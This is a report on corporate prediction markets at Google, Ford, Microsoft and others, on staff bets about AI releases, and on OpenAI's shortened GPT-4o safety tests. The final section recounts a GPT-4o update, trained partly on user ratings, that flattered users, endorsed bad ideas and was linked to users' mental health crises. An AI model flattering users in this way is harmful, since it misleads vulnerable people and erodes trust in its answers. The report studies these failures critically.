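In a market with two outcomes, "on time" and "late", and with b = 100, each outcome starts at a price of 50%. An engineer privately thinks the project has a 20% chance of being on time, and buys "late" shares until the price of "on time" falls to 20%. This takes 100 × ln 4, or about 139 shares. C rises from about 69 to about 161, so the engineer pays about 92. If the project is late, the shares pay 139 and the engineer gains 47, but if it is on time, the engineer loses the 92.

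By the engineer's own estimate, the bet is worth about 19 on average (0.8 × 47 − 0.2 × 92). It would be worth about 17 if the engineer stopped when "on time" reached 30%, and about 15 if they pushed it down to 10%. An engineer who cares only about the bet therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they actually believe.

A manager who wants the project to look healthy can buy "on time" shares until the price is back at 50%. This costs 47, and the manager loses all of it if the project is late. The engineer can then buy more "late" shares at the original price. Keeping the price up is therefore possible but expensive, at least while the doubters have play money to spend. The cost depends on b. With b = 10, every sum in the example would be a tenth as large, and one person could move the price a long way for very little. With a very large b, a few traders could hardly move the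 price from where the organisers set it.

### Google, Ford and Firm X

The largest study of company markets, Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), covers Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate it calls Firm X. A 2013 draft identifies Firm X as Koch Industries and describes how each firm ran its markets. Bo Cowgill helped start Google's markets as an employee, several years before he became an economist.

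| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Contracts | 1,116 | 149 | 4,278 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
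| Trading partner | Other employees | Software using the logarithmic rule | Software using the logarithmic rule |
| Prizes | Raffle worth $10,000 a quarter | Lottery for several $100 gift certificates | None, but the firm publicised its best traders |

Google's markets centred on quarterly targets, such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a product would be finished on time. Prices appeared on the intranet home page. A third of the questions, including one about the reviews of a Star Wars film, were for fun and meant to attract people to the serious ones. Google gave out raffle tickets in proportion to each trader's play money. A single prize for the richest trader would have rewarded wild bets on unlikely outcomes. Ford asked about weekly sales of six vehicle lines and about which new features would appeal to focus groups. Almost all of Firm X's questions concerned outside events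 such as commodity prices, unemployment and elections.

Prices at Google and Firm X were roughly calibrated. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets with experts using mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. In the published article, the markets' error was up to 25% lower than the experts'. In the draft, it was 26% lower at Ford, 27% lower at Google, and 8 or 9% lower at Firm X, depending on the type of question. Because the gaps are squared, a 25% cut in this measure means that a typical miss shrinks by only about 13%.

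The experts also differed in how hard they had tried. Ford employed professional forecasters and planned its parts orders and production around their sales forecasts, which few of the traders could see. It was an achievement for the traders to beat them, but the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's evidence is statistically much stronger, but its "experts" were mostly product managers asked by the organisers to divide the possible results into five equally likely ranges, and they may have spent only a few minutes on the task.

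Firm X's markets showed almost no systematic bias. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to participants' long practice, since the average participant made about 220 trades. The subject matter probably helped too. One question was about the price of spandex in China, and no employee had a reason to hide their opinion on that, so these markets provide little evidence about whether betting brings out beliefs that staff would otherwise keep to themselves.

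Ford's markets on new features did worst. Traders gave middling odds to features that divided employees, and those features apparently never won enough support in the focus groups. After only about two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price, which meant the bets could no longer be checked against an outside result. Even so, the company said in 2011 that it had decided against a Ford-branded bike carrier and an in-car vacuum based on the trading.

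At Google, too, a market price seems to have influenced a decision. For six quarters in a row the company had failed to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders kept betting that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive acknowledged the harsh betting and joked about being outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and made the hire that quarter. This is one anecdote, and six failed quarters were already a strong hint that the plans needed changing. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether having a market changed the result by choosing at random which targets got one, but Google had too few targets to detect an effect of plausible size.

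### Optimism at Google

Google's traders were too hopeful about their own company. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that contracts on outcomes that were good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points on average. In markets with only two outcomes, the better one for Google traded at an average of 46%, but it came true for only 20% of the trades. There were only 50 of these markets, so a few heavily traded disappointments could have widened the gap. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the whole bias, though, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bias was largest.

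Traders were too optimistic only about results that employees controlled, such as finishing a project or opening an office. They were not significantly too optimistic about demand for Google's products, and they were slightly too pessimistic about outside news. This bias is a serious problem for a company that wants to know whether its schedule is realistic.

New employees were more likely than others to take the optimistic side. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken targets for forecasts. Google told teams to expect to meet about 65% of their targets. The optimistic bias was also 4.4 points larger the day after Google's shares rose by 2%, about a normal daily swing, but the effect was gone a day later. A rise in the share price has almost no bearing on whether software will be ready by the end of the quarter, so part of the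 optimism was probably sincere and came from a good mood rather than a wish to impress anyone.

In the 2013 draft's estimates, the optimism fell from about 21 percentage points in April 2005 to zero by September 2007. More experienced traders were more likely to bet against the market's errors, and traders who had lost money tended to leave. Only about 36% of those who traded in one quarter traded again in the next.

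Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found that people with inside knowledge of a project, meaning team members and their friends, made about 10% of the trades. These traders leaned optimistic, although the evidence is statistically clear only for the friends, and they made no reliable profit. The draft doesn't establish whether they were overconfident or trying to make their projects look good. The corrections came from other well-placed staff, above all software engineers who had been at headquarters longer and had less at stake.

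Google's market became accurate, but apparently not because project teams used it to reveal private doubts about being on schedule. Some worried team members may have bet against their own projects, since a few such bets would not show up in the group averages. But on average, bets by the people closest to the work were no more informative than anyone else's, and a company would have lost little accuracy by excluding them.

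People who sat close together also made similar bets. Using the coordinates of employees' desks, Cowgill and colleagues found that an employee was 12 to 20% more likely to take one side of a trade if a colleague 10 feet away had bet the same way. Employees on different floors of the same building agreed no more than employees in different cities. Google moved people about every 90 days, which let the researchers check whether like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Bets resembled those of present and past neighbours but not those of future ones, so opinions seem to have spread between neighbours. A hundred bets from one open-plan office may therefore represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The finding also suggests that colleagues share doubts with each other even when they don't tell their managers.

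### Markets on shipping dates

Other firms used markets to forecast when a project would be finished. The earliest known case is a software project at Siemens in Austria, which Gerhard Ortner described in 1998. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz later wrote, in a summary quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, that traders were certain the firm would miss its deadline, while the usual planning tools showed that it could still be met. Yagudin and colleagues list this as a case where betting predicted deadlines better than the company's other methods.

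Hewlett-Packard got a similar result with printer sales, where thinly traded markets beat the company's own forecasts. Both companies used real money and only 20 to 60 traders. Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped running the markets when its collaboration with Caltech researchers ended.

The best-known market on a project deadline opened at Microsoft in 2004. A manager who had heard a talk by Todd Proebsting, a Microsoft researcher, wanted to know when their team would finish some testing software. The launch was officially scheduled for November, a few months away. KDnuggets (2007) reports that Proebsting offered six contracts: one for an early release, one for each month from November to February, and one for any later date.

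Proebsting spoke about what was probably the same market at a conference in December 2005. He said it had predicted the shipping date much better than the manager had, according to an attendee's notes in Bayesian Investor's *Prediction Markets Summit* (2005). *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2026), by the trading firm Keyrock, claims that Microsoft's traders recognised a doomed project weeks before management acknowledged the problem.

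Proebsting also described a mistake in the contract's design, which did not specify whether a product with fewer features would count. Once prices pointed to a delay, traders began to wonder whether managers would cut features to meet the date, and prices fluctuated as a result.

Microsoft later ran about a dozen schedule markets, which Henry Berg, one of the organisers, lists in *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (2007). He called them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The highest-priced outcome usually happened, and when it didn't, an adjacent one usually did. Berg conceded that Microsoft had too little data to score the forecasts properly. He was also judging markets he had promoted, though he was frank in his slides about the trouble they caused.

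Some of the schedule markets undermined managers, and in one case someone shut a market early. All the traders could see the prices, so a whole team might learn that its project was late before its manager had a plan. Berg also found that nobody was interested in a forecast while a project was on schedule, or had time for one once it had slipped. Most of the groups that tried the markets found them interesting but did not adopt them.

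Hanson (2007), in *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, was struck by how little interest companies showed in the use where markets helped most. He suggested that employees routinely give finishing dates that are too early, and that bosses prefer software managers who do so because a short estimate suggests ability. If he is right, an accurate forecast takes away the early date that both sides want. Proebsting's experience at Microsoft partly fits this explanation, since middle managers objected but top management did not.

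Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management had a market closed or restricted after its prices pointed to problems with a project. One of those projects became a notorious failure, which they were not free to name. They suggest that, embarrassment aside, management may already have known of the problem and seen no benefit in telling everyone else, or may have worried that staff who knew of a coming failure would become insiders under securities law. Google's first market ended more quietly, after its main advocates left.

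These successes are also the ones people chose to write up. Yagudin and colleagues argue that academics who study prediction markets have an incentive to exaggerate the markets' promise, and seldom explain why they moved on to other subjects. They add that the markets beat sales and scheduling methods from twenty years ago, which have since improved.

### From deadlines to dangerous models

An AI company could copy the Siemens or Microsoft market almost directly, with bets on whether a model's safety tests will be finished by a certain date. The contract would have to list the tests, for the same reason that Microsoft's should have listed the features.

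Finding enough informed traders would be harder. Firm X managed with 57, but they traded for nearly five years on subjects that anyone could read about. Perhaps 20 people know the details of an unreleased model's test results, and the question may be open for only three weeks. Google's markets covered just over 60% of its quarterly targets, because some projects were too secret for a market open to everyone. Google also avoided the questions that bore most directly on its share price, such as advertising revenue. An AI company that also left out secret projects might have no market on its most dangerous model.

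Anonymity is also weaker in a small group. If only four people have seen a worrying result and the price drops that afternoon, their manager can guess who traded. A public ranking of the best traders, which both Google and Firm X had, could later show who had profited from a colleague's failure. Yagudin and colleagues also cite a review of laboratory markets, which found that prices reflect public information much better than private information, so a market may be poor at revealing doubts that staff keep to themselves.

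Some traders could also change the result. Berg noted that one person on a software team could conceivably delay a project into a later month, and Strumpf said that employees can spoil a project far more easily than they can rescue it. A tester who had bet on a delay could cause one by repeating an experiment. Prizes of $25 to $100 per active trader, as at Google, give staff little incentive to do this, but also little incentive to research their bets or be candid.

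Staff who bet on a failure can lose because the company acts on their doubts. When Google changed its plans and hired its executive, anyone who had bet on another failure that quarter lost, even if they had been right about the original plan. If an AI company saw a low price for "the safeguards will hold" and strengthened them, the doubters who prompted the improvement would lose their play money. Some contracts would never pay out because the company had postponed the release they referred to.

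Employees of an AI company may own shares worth far more than any prize the market offers, which gives them a reason to keep a visible price high. Google's experience suggests that they might be too optimistic even if they aren't trying to influence anyone. Its traders took about two years to lose their optimism, on questions that resolved every quarter. In a new market, executives should therefore take a low price for "ready on time" more seriously than a high one.

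The comparison with sales and deadlines fails for rare harms, because the market offers staff little reward for correcting the price. Suppose a contract pays out if a model contributes to a catastrophe within a year. The price is 1%, and an employee believes the true risk is 2%. With b = 100, moving the price to 2% gains the employee about 69 units if the catastrophe happens and loses about 1 if it doesn't. At a 2% risk, the expected gain is about 0.4 units, against 19 for the engineer who doubted the deadline. Doubling the risk of a catastrophe matters far more than a late project, but the expected reward for pointing it out is about one fiftieth as large. The employee would also receive the prize, a raffle ticket, only after the company had helped to cause a catastrophe.

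No one could check afterwards whether a market's price for a rare catastrophe was accurate, and the same is true of any other estimate of such a risk. At Google, 157 questions were enough to detect a bias of 10 percentage points, but no AI company releases enough models to detect an error of one point.

A company could instead offer contracts on nearer events, such as whether outside testers will break a model's safeguards within 30 days of release. Such questions resolve quickly and often, so traders could learn from their mistakes. Ford did something similar when it asked about focus groups rather than eventual sales, and those markets were its least accurate, although they had only two weeks to improve. Even a perfect forecast of what testers will find in a month would leave out the dangers that testers don't know how to look for.

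## Why Google closed and rebuilt its internal market, and what AI companies have tried since

Accurate forecasts from staff help a company only if someone uses them. Google has built an internal prediction market twice, so it is the best place to look for evidence that anyone uses such forecasts. The first market, Prophit, opened in 2005, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied its trades. The current one, Gleangen, opened in 2020.

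### Prophit

Prophit began as a side project under Google's policy of letting employees spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas. Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, describes the pilot as the work of Bo Cowgill's "20% team". The team consulted the economist Hal Varian on how to design and pitch the market. Google's executives respected Varian, who later became the company's chief economist. Staff bet in a play currency called Goobles, according to The Dartmouth (2008).

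The market had powerful supporters and reasonably accurate prices, but nobody regularly relied on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Prophit closed because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. A manager who depended on the prices would have had a reason to keep the market open after the founders left. The best-known decision it influenced, hiring a senior executive, came about because another executive happened to notice the odds.

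Accounts differ on when Google's internal market closed. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) gives its dates as 2005 to 2007, though that may only be the period the published research covers. According to an abstract of Schwarz's essay in Asterisk magazine, *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Google abandoned the project in 2011, and the legal and political complications of online gambling in the United States blocked a public launch.

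### Gleangen

Dan Schwarz, a software engineer at Google, created Gleangen in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. By December 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions on it. About seven times as many employees had used Gleangen as had traded on Prophit.

Gleangen was simpler to use than an ordinary exchange. Employees saw the current consensus on a probability, a date or a number, and could say with one click that it should be higher or lower. They could also enter a range and how confident they were in it. The software turned the range into an offer to buy and an offer to sell, used the confidence to set the size of the bet, and matched people who disagreed. Someone who thought a project had a 30 to 40% chance of finishing on time would in effect offer to buy at 30 and sell at 40. Employees with a good record could place larger bets, which gave them more influence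 on the consensus.

Anyone could propose a question, and moderators rewrote those without a clear outcome. The subjects included the pandemic, engineering milestones and new technology. Schwarz and Taylor judged the market "fairly accurate" on its first 200 probability questions, though they wrote this on a page inviting Google's cloud customers to build something similar.

The Googlers who spoke to Alexander saw no evidence that company leaders used the forecasts much when making decisions. The most popular use seemed to be by ordinary employees who wanted to know when they would have to return to the office. In a Hacker News discussion of Schwarz's essay, a commenter familiar with the market said that most use was casual and that top bettors became known among Google staff much as people who made popular memes did.

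Schwarz came to think that Gleangen's questions were the wrong ones. Employees forecast whether Google would build large language models into Gmail by spring 2023, and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the next version of Google's LaMDA would have. Executives would have preferred the same forecasts about Microsoft's Outlook and OpenAI's next GPT model, because they could ask their own teams about Gmail and had the power to change the answer. Schwarz added that forecasts about competitors avoid nearly all the office politics of forecasts about colleagues.

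This advice only partly helps a company decide whether to release a model. Forecasts about rivals matter to that decision, since OpenAI's safety framework takes into account what competitors have already released. But staff's private doubts are about the company's own model and schedule, the subjects on which Schwarz found forecasts hardest to use.

### Why accurate markets go unused

Schwarz's essay gives some support to Hanson's explanation that accurate forecasts take away the early dates managers prefer. It concluded that acting on forecasts of internal progress requires "understanding the moral mazes that managers face". But Schwarz has since put more weight on a lack of demand. In a 2026 essay for Asterisk, he sorted about 194,000 contracts on the public betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket and found 6,797 that looked potentially useful. In several categories, including government policy,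 he saw evidence that heavily traded contracts were accurate but no evidence that anyone was acting on them.

Schwarz's most telling example is Metaculus, a forecasting website where he was once chief technology officer. It has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with minimal effect on institutions. Public forecasts about disease or technology rarely embarrass the reader's own boss, so embarrassment can't fully explain why they have so little effect. Schwarz has an interest here, because he now runs a company that sells AI forecasts and argues that they may replace markets. An AI forecaster could make public questions cheaper to answer, but it would lack information that employees have kept to themselves.

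Varian blamed securities law. The probabilities Google most wanted were on matters such as a possible acquisition, known only to a small group. Once that group trades, the price reveals what they know, and "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider". Google therefore needed questions that mattered to the company but revealed nothing financially critical, and Varian found few. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't rule out every sensitive subject. Alexander reports that most of Gleangen was confidential because it dealt with corporate secrets, and thousands of people still used it.

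Money and staff time explain less of Google's decision to close its market. A small team built Gleangen in under a year, and Prophit's prizes had cost little. If each of Gleangen's first 175,000 predictions took a minute, together they took about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Google could easily spare that time if the forecasts were useful. But Yagudin and colleagues point out that information has little value if it changes no decision, and may not be worth even a modest amount of time or money.

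These explanations lead to different expectations about which markets survive and what would help the others.

| Reason for disuse | Markets that should survive | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Prices embarrass managers | Those on outside events | Show each price only to the manager concerned |
| Nobody has to decide the question | Those tied to a pending decision, even an awkward one | Have the person who decides write the question |
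| Prices create legal risk | Those on matters that would not move the share price | Limit who can trade and see prices |
| Markets cost too much to run | Those with few questions and little moderation | Automate the software and the question-writing |

The cases so far fit more than one row. Firm X's long-running market dealt mostly with outside events, which neither embarrassed its managers nor gave away its secrets. Gleangen is more informative because its pandemic questions embarrassed few people at Google, yet executives appear to have ignored the forecasts, while employees who had to plan their own return to the office looked them up. This suggests that executives ignored them because they had no decision to make with them. Embarrassment or legal worry is a more likely explanation at the four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it pointed to trouble,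 since those prices plainly mattered to someone.

An experiment could test whether managers ignore market forecasts because the forecasts embarrass them or because they are irrelevant. A company would run forecasts on several dozen projects, choose at random whether all staff or only the responsible manager saw each price, and record whether the plan changed within a month. If embarrassment is the obstacle, managers should act more often on the forecasts that only they can see. If they ignore both kinds equally, they probably don't need the answers. Google had too few quarterly targets for a similar test, so several companies would have to pool their results. For now, Yagudin and colleagues are more confident that company markets fail to catch on than they are about why.

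### Markets inside AI companies

Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where employees bet fake money on matters such as when a team will finish a project, according to Kubinec's newsletter article *Prediction markets*, which cites the technology news site The Information. Schwarz and Taylor confirm first-hand that Google staff forecast engineering milestones. The claim about Anthropic is second-hand, and Kubinec doesn't mention how many people trade there, how accurate the prices are or who reads them.

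None of these accounts describes a company using a market price in a release decision, though one may have done so without disclosing it. A market on finishing dates could inform that decision if it covered the safety tests. If the price implied a one in four chance that the biology tests would be finished by launch day, an executive could postpone the launch or add staff.

Gleangen's history suggests that the executive might never look at the market price. The company could require the person in charge of the release to comment briefly in writing on the price before approving a launch date. This would take a few minutes and tie the forecast to a decision that someone has to make anyway.

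Writing the questions would take more work than running the software. In Collier's interview *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz called good questions one of the major bottlenecks in forecasting. He said most questions fail because they are so trivial that every competent forecaster gives the same answer after half an hour's research. Questions about AI also go out of date quickly. A Hacker News commenter recalled one that used the best score on the Penn Treebank, then a standard test, to measure the progress of language models. Researchers switched to other tests and stopped reporting the score, so the answer came to depend on the test's popularity. A safety question tied to one evaluation could have the same problem if the evaluation team replaced that evaluation while the question was still open.

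### Staff bets on public sites

Employees no longer need an internal market to bet on their company's models, because Polymarket and Kalshi offer contracts on when AI companies will release new models. The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million by mid-December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information found that four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting on a release by the 13th.

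Bets on other OpenAI products looked more suspicious. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, drawing on Wired's reporting, describes an analysis by the data firm Unusual Whales. Thirteen accounts with no previous activity appeared within 40 hours of the unveiling of ChatGPT's browser and staked $309,486 on its launch date. The analysis flagged 60 accounts in all, for bets that included the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. The timing suggests inside knowledge but doesn't identify the accounts' owners.

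In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee after finding that they had used confidential company information on prediction markets. The company had recently updated its policy to ban this explicitly, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses and found that few had explicit rules.

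In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a Google software engineer in a case involving larger sums (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. Kubinec had doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI's plans would risk a valuable job for a few thousand dollars, but a profit of $1.2 million would be a stronger temptation.

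Companies differ in how strictly they limit employees' trading on prediction markets. OpenAI bars trades that exploit inside knowledge, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from any position connected to the company. Apple set out its own restrictions in a November 2026 filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

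Release-date contracts on these sites are a poor guide to employees' private doubts, because they pay out based on whether executives launch the model, whatever employees think of it. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has praised the way it gives people a financial incentive to "divulge information to the market". With a release-date contract, that incentive would lead an employee who thinks the model is unsafe, but expects executives to launch it anyway, to bet on the launch. The bet would push the price up and make it look as if insiders had confidence in the model. If the price falls, outsiders can't tell whether testers found a danger or the company ran short of computing power.

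### What a leaked price could do

The public sites also make an internal market riskier to run. Suppose employees at an AI company put the chance of a launch by Thursday at 90%, while a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if the launch happens costs 40 cents. Anyone who can see the internal price can expect to more than double their money. Google's first traders had no comparable place to trade on Prophit's prices. With thousands of people on an internal market, as on Gleangen, a company would struggle to identify who had leaked or used a price.

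A market price on a safety question could harm the company if outsiders saw it. Suppose staff put a 9% chance on a new model's safeguards failing within a year in a way that causes serious injury, and a journalist gets the number. Readers would not know whether it came from forty specialists or from three people with play money to spare. If the company had released the model and someone was later hurt, a lawyer could present the price as proof that executives knew of the danger. Even if the 9% was a careful estimate of a risk that the executives had good reasons to accept, it would look worse in court than no estimate at all. A company that expects this has a motive not to ask its staff.

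An AI company could ask safer questions in its internal market. "Will the team finish the biology tests by the 14th?" reveals much less than "Will the model cross the threshold for biological weapons?", and a leaked answer would cause less alarm. The first question, though, covers only doubts about the schedule. To ask about the danger itself, the company could limit trading to staff who already know the test results, but that might leave too few traders.

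A market also reveals its forecast to everyone who trades in it, because traders have to see the price to know whether they disagree with it. A poll can collect the same estimates and show the result only to the people making the decision.

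## GPT-4o at OpenAI: shortened tests in 2024 and overruled testers in 2025

OpenAI's executives twice went ahead with a release of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT until August 2025, knowing that staff had doubts. Before the model's launch in 2024, staff complained that they had too little time for safety tests. A year later, some of the company's expert testers felt that something was wrong with an update, but the company released it to everyone.

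### A week of tests before a fixed date

OpenAI (2023) set up its Safety Advisory Group in the first version of its safety framework, which took effect that December. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply the new rules. In July 2024 the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that testers compressed the evaluations into one week to meet it, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three sources, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation.

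OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for several weeks and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the team had also agreed on a fallback with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

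The fallback was sensible because it let executives keep their date without releasing a model that had failed, so they had less reason to explain away a bad result. But it protected users only if a week of testing was enough to reveal a danger. The preparedness team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which was meant to catch the testers' oversights, that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

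Many of the dismayed employees expected GPT-4o to pass. They were apparently right, since OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A poll or prediction market on whether the model would pass would have shown strong confidence, and so might one on whether the team would finish on time. To learn what the staff actually doubted, someone would have had to ask how likely a week of tests was to find a dangerous ability if the model had one, and how much a month of tests would improve the odds.

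The complaints did not delay the launch. Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, and the complaints may have contributed to that. The preparedness team member recalled that the team concluded, "Let's not do it again." Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

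The promise of more time seems to have lasted less than a year. In April 2025 the Financial Times spoke to eight people who tested models for OpenAI, as staff or for outside organisations. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), they said they had "just days" for evaluations that once took several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compared this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 and quoted a current tester who called the change reckless.

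When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. In it, OpenAI argued that it now released models too often to test each one slowly. Every model the framework covers goes through automated evaluations, and OpenAI adds "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. Some of the people doing the testing thought they had too few days. The number of days is a crude measure of thoroughness, though, because automation may well allow a team to learn more in a week than it could in 2023.

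### How a flattering update passed its review

By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later explained that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

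The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. The version that did best with users became known inside the company as HH.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
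| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing ("vibe check") | Experienced model designers' judgement of how the model behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

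The hands-on testers were on the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a weaker version of the warning. It said staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on tests, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed flattery among themselves and the executives heard only that the tone was off. The wording that reached the executives matters because "it feels off" is easier to dismiss than "it flatters people". The employees also spoke to the Times months later, when HH was notorious, and may have remembered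 a vague unease as a clear warning. Dated messages from the Slack channel could settle the question, but neither the company nor the Times has published them.

OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. But they would have liked it whether it was a better model or just flattered them, so the trial could not show which was true. The offline evaluations included no test for sycophancy, so the good results were hardly evidence against the testers. In the newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert put the number of signals that OpenAI checked before release in the hundreds, but more measurements do not help if none of them measures the fault. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its automated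 tests and user trials over the testers' vibe checks.

In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders had also received a stream of odd emails from people outside the company who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it. Anyone who compared those emails with the testers' unease would have had two separate reasons to suspect the same fault. The testers' doubts, like those of the engineers on the Challenger teleconference, counted for little without measurements to support them.

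OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The fuller account of 2 May mentioned them and described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

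Listening to the testers would not have solved the whole problem. If executives had withheld HH, users would still have had GG, the late-March version that OpenAI went back to, partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had just written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can account for at most a few of these cases. Testers who compare each candidate only with the previous version may also miss a fault that grows a little with every update.

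### Earlier warnings and later promises

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional harm since 2020, when developers used the company's technology in Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

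Other employees had relevant knowledge that they shared only after someone raised the subject. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards employees approached him at lunch or wrote to him on Slack, and some described the difficult experiences of relatives and friends.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It said it would do so on the strength of testers' impressions if necessary, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to:

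- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- add tests for sycophancy to its reviews, and improve its other evaluations and user trials
- let volunteers try some models before launch
- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations

The tests for sycophancy were overdue, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. This is good evidence that OpenAI improved the model, but it doesn't show whether testers gained any influence.

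The clearest evidence on the promise to block launches dates from September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as intended, that can block a model from use inside the company as well as from public release. Covering internal use goes further than the promise did. But an evaluation produces a measured result, and the harder part of the promise was to stop a launch when the measurements look fine but testers are uneasy. OpenAI has apparently not reported doing so.

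OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes an audit of how ChatGPT's models responded to users in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. The auditors tested the same developer access point twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. They argued that audits can't be reliable unless companies are open about their updates. OpenAI's promise to announce updates covered the models in ChatGPT, so a change for developers may not have broken it.

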